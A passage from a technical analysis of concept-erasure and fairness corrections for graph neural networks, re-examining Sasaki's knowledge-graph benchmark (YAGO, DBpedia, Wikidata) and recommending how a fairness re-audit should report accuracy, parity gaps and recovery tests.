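Bose and Hamilton tested with classifiers of the same design as those used in training, so a different design might have recovered more of the information they tried to remove. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested later methods on biographies labelled with gender and profession. Men and women in the same profession were still distinguishable after several nonlinear corrections. Their own method, which repeatedly reduces a general measure of statistical dependence, made the two genders overlap. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also reports that recovery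 was close to chance in some settings, but its method protects better when it keeps fewer dimensions, which leaves less room for other information.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used a more demanding test. They trained five classifiers (logistic regression, one based on decision trees, and three neural networks) on data set aside for this purpose. They found that most of the well-known methods for removing group information fail to do so accurately.

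### When removal creates a new gap

Successful removal can also make predictions less fair. If the embeddings contain no information about gender and the model has no other access to it, then the model has to predict each occupation equally often for men and women. When the base rates differ, this causes errors, and Parikh and colleagues cite a lower limit for them:

error rate for men + error rate for women ≥ difference between their base rates

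Two ways of removing group information from people's representations were compared on a Dutch census dataset. One removes it across everyone together, and the other removes it separately among people with the same true outcome.

| Dutch data | Prediction quality (AUC) | Recovery of group | Recovery among people with the same outcome | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
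| Removed overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Removed within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Overall removal nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it raised the equalised odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and made the predictions much worse. It would have passed a recovery test on the whole population, although the group was still easy to recover among people with the same outcome.

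Removal within each outcome kept the error rates similar and reduced accuracy only slightly, but left most of the parity gap. Parikh and colleagues also argue that being able to recover a group from a representation isn't itself unfair, since features relevant to the task may differ between groups. A recovery test can refute the claim that a method removed gender, but only comparing predictions can show whether the model treats men and women differently.

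### Sasaki's benchmark

Sasaki compared an uncorrected baseline and seven corrections for graph neural networks:

- **FairGNN** uses adversarial training.
- **NIFTY** alters people's features and drops links during training, so that predictions depend less on them.
- **FairSIN** adds information intended to neutralise the sensitive attribute.
- **FairGB** rebalances the groups during training.
- **Undersampling** removes some people from the data before training.
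- **FairDrop** removes links that contribute to biased predictions.
- **BIND** removes the people who contribute most to biased predictions.

The benchmark combines these with four types of network and three rules for when to stop training, which makes 96 possible settings for each graph. Three of the nine graphs are knowledge graphs:

| Graph | People | People with both labels | Prediction | Share in each group |
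|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 127,752 | 57,200 | Politics, government, education or academia | Western 49%, others 47% |
| DBpedia | 152,035 | 3,257 | The same | Western 67%, others 55% |
| Wikidata | 1,108,347 | 85,725 | Politician | Men 77%, women 21% |

#### Why so many of the men are politicians

The 77% can't be typical of Wikidata. The most common occupation there in March 2021 was researcher, at 20%, so politicians made up a smaller share. Even if every politician had been a man, politicians would have made up less than half of the men with a recorded occupation. Wikidata12k, by contrast, had almost no gap.

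Most of the 56-point difference therefore probably comes from how Sasaki selected people. Fewer than 8% of the people in this graph have both a gender and an occupation label. Gaps in Wikidata can't explain this, because the 2021 counts imply that at least 48% of people in Wikidata had both.

Links between people may also affect the gap. Editors may record family ties more often for politicians than for other people, and some women may be in the graph mainly as politicians' wives or daughters. Counting male and female politicians before and after each selection step would show where the gap arises.

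#### Results for the standard network

These are the average results for GCN, a standard graph neural network, when training stopped at the highest accuracy. Accuracy is in per cent and the parity gap in percentage points.

| Method | YAGO accuracy | YAGO gap | DBpedia accuracy | DBpedia gap | Wikidata accuracy | Wikidata gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.9 | 24.4 | 54.9 | 10.0 | 67.1 | 2.0 |
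| FairGNN | 66.5 | 18.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 66.5 | 0.2 |
| NIFTY | 71.3 | 23.1 | 59.1 | 14.7 | 67.8 | 5.4 |
| FairSIN | 71.1 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 18.0 | 73.0 | 21.1 |
| Undersampling | 69.5 | 23.6 | 56.7 | 11.9 | 72.2 | 19.5 |
| FairDrop | 61.6 | 12.5 | 56.0 | 7.1 | 66.7 | 2.0 |

FairGB ran out of memory on all three graphs, and BIND did not finish within 24 hours.

On Wikidata, FairSIN and undersampling made the predictions more accurate and the parity gap much larger. Part of this increase is expected, because a more accurate model should reproduce the gap in the labels. But FairSIN also increased the recall gap, which different base rates don't require. FairGNN has the smallest parity gap, but it is slightly less accurate than labelling everyone a politician, which would be right 66.8% of the time.

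YAGO is a better test of the corrections because its base rates are almost equal. FairDrop halved the gap but lowered accuracy by more than eight points. NIFTY and FairSIN slightly improved accuracy and slightly reduced the gap, but it stayed above 20 points.

The DBpedia results are little help in judging the corrections, because every method was right less often than the 61.1% that would come from always answering "politics, government, education or academia".

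The runs behind FairDrop's averages on YAGO may also have differed widely. Sasaki repeated each test five times with different splits of the data and reported the variances. Many of the accuracy variances are 0.00, which is too small for percentages, so Sasaki probably calculated the variances on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them by 100. If so, FairDrop's parity gap had a standard deviation of about 10 points and its accuracy one of about 8. Results like these could occur if some runs resembled the uncorrected network and others learned almost nothing.

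Sasaki concludes that accuracy and fairness conflict more clearly in knowledge graphs than in the other graphs. Across settings, the correlation between accuracy and the parity gap was 0.88 for YAGO, 0.84 for DBpedia and 0.67 for Wikidata. However, a network that fails to learn and gives everyone the same answer has low accuracy and no parity gap, so failed runs could account for much of this correlation.

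#### The effect of the stopping rule

During training, a program regularly tests the network on separate data and keeps the version with the best score. Sasaki used three scores: accuracy, F1 (which combines precision and recall), and a mixed score:

mixed score = accuracy + F1 − half of (parity gap + recall gap)

On the knowledge graphs, the stopping rule accounted for 47% of the explained variation in the parity gap and 50% in the recall gap. The choice of correction accounted for 48% of each, and the type of network for at most 4%. A developer who changes the correction and the stopping rule together can't tell which one reduced the gap.

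A network that has learned nothing can also get a good mixed score. On the Wikidata data, a network that called everyone a politician would score 0.67 + 0.80 = 1.47, because its gaps are zero, while FairSIN's GCN results would score 1.38. The FairSIN score uses 0.82 as the F1, although that figure is printed as the AUC, because the two sets of results appear to have been swapped.

Sasaki also gives results for the mixed score with H2GCN, a different type of network. On YAGO, the uncorrected H2GCN had a parity gap of 7.3 points, smaller than any correction achieved with GCN, but its accuracy was only 58.9%. With FairSIN, H2GCN had an accuracy of 71.3% and a gap of 17.8 points. Both figures are better than those of the uncorrected GCN, but the network, correction and stopping rule all differ, so the improvement can't be credited to FairSIN alone.

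### What a re-audit should report

A re-audit should start by stating what the model will be used for and the standard of comparison. If editors will use the model to fill in missing occupations, its predictions should match the true occupations equally well for men and women. If a careers service will use it, reproducing the 56-point gap in Sasaki's Wikidata sample would be a poor goal, especially since the gap seems to come largely from how the people were selected.

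The report should give several fairness metrics together with the accuracy for each group. Three imaginary models show why, using the labelled people in Sasaki's Wikidata graph:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Parity gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone a politician | 66.8% | 77.0% | 21.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Is right about every man and calls 77% of women politicians | 89.8% | 100% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |
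| Makes no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 55.7 | 0 |

The second model wrongly labels more than half of the women as politicians. It would still look excellent in a report that gave only the overall accuracy and the two gaps. Women are only 18% of the labelled people, so these errors hardly affect the overall accuracy.

Auditors should train the corrected and uncorrected models several times, with the same data splits and stopping rule. They should publish the number of people in each group and the result of every run, because an average can hide that a correction works in three runs and ruins the model in two. They should also compare the results with those of a model that always gives the most common answer.

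To test whether gender or nationality can still be recovered from the finished embeddings, auditors should train linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict them. They should test the classifiers on people whose data was not used to fit the correction or train the classifiers, then repeat the test among people with the same occupation. Sasaki's benchmark has no recovery test, so it can't show whether any of the methods removed gender or nationality from the networks' representations.

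A re-audit also needs a date, because later changes to the graph can undo a correction. Suppose 20% of the men and 10% of the women in a graph are engineers. A corrected model finds 50% of the male engineers and 90% of the female engineers, and wrongly labels 10% of the non-engineers in each group as engineers. It predicts "engineer" for 18% of each group, so the parity gap is zero. If an import then raises the share of engineers among women to 20%, the same model predicts "engineer" for 26% of women and still 18% of men.
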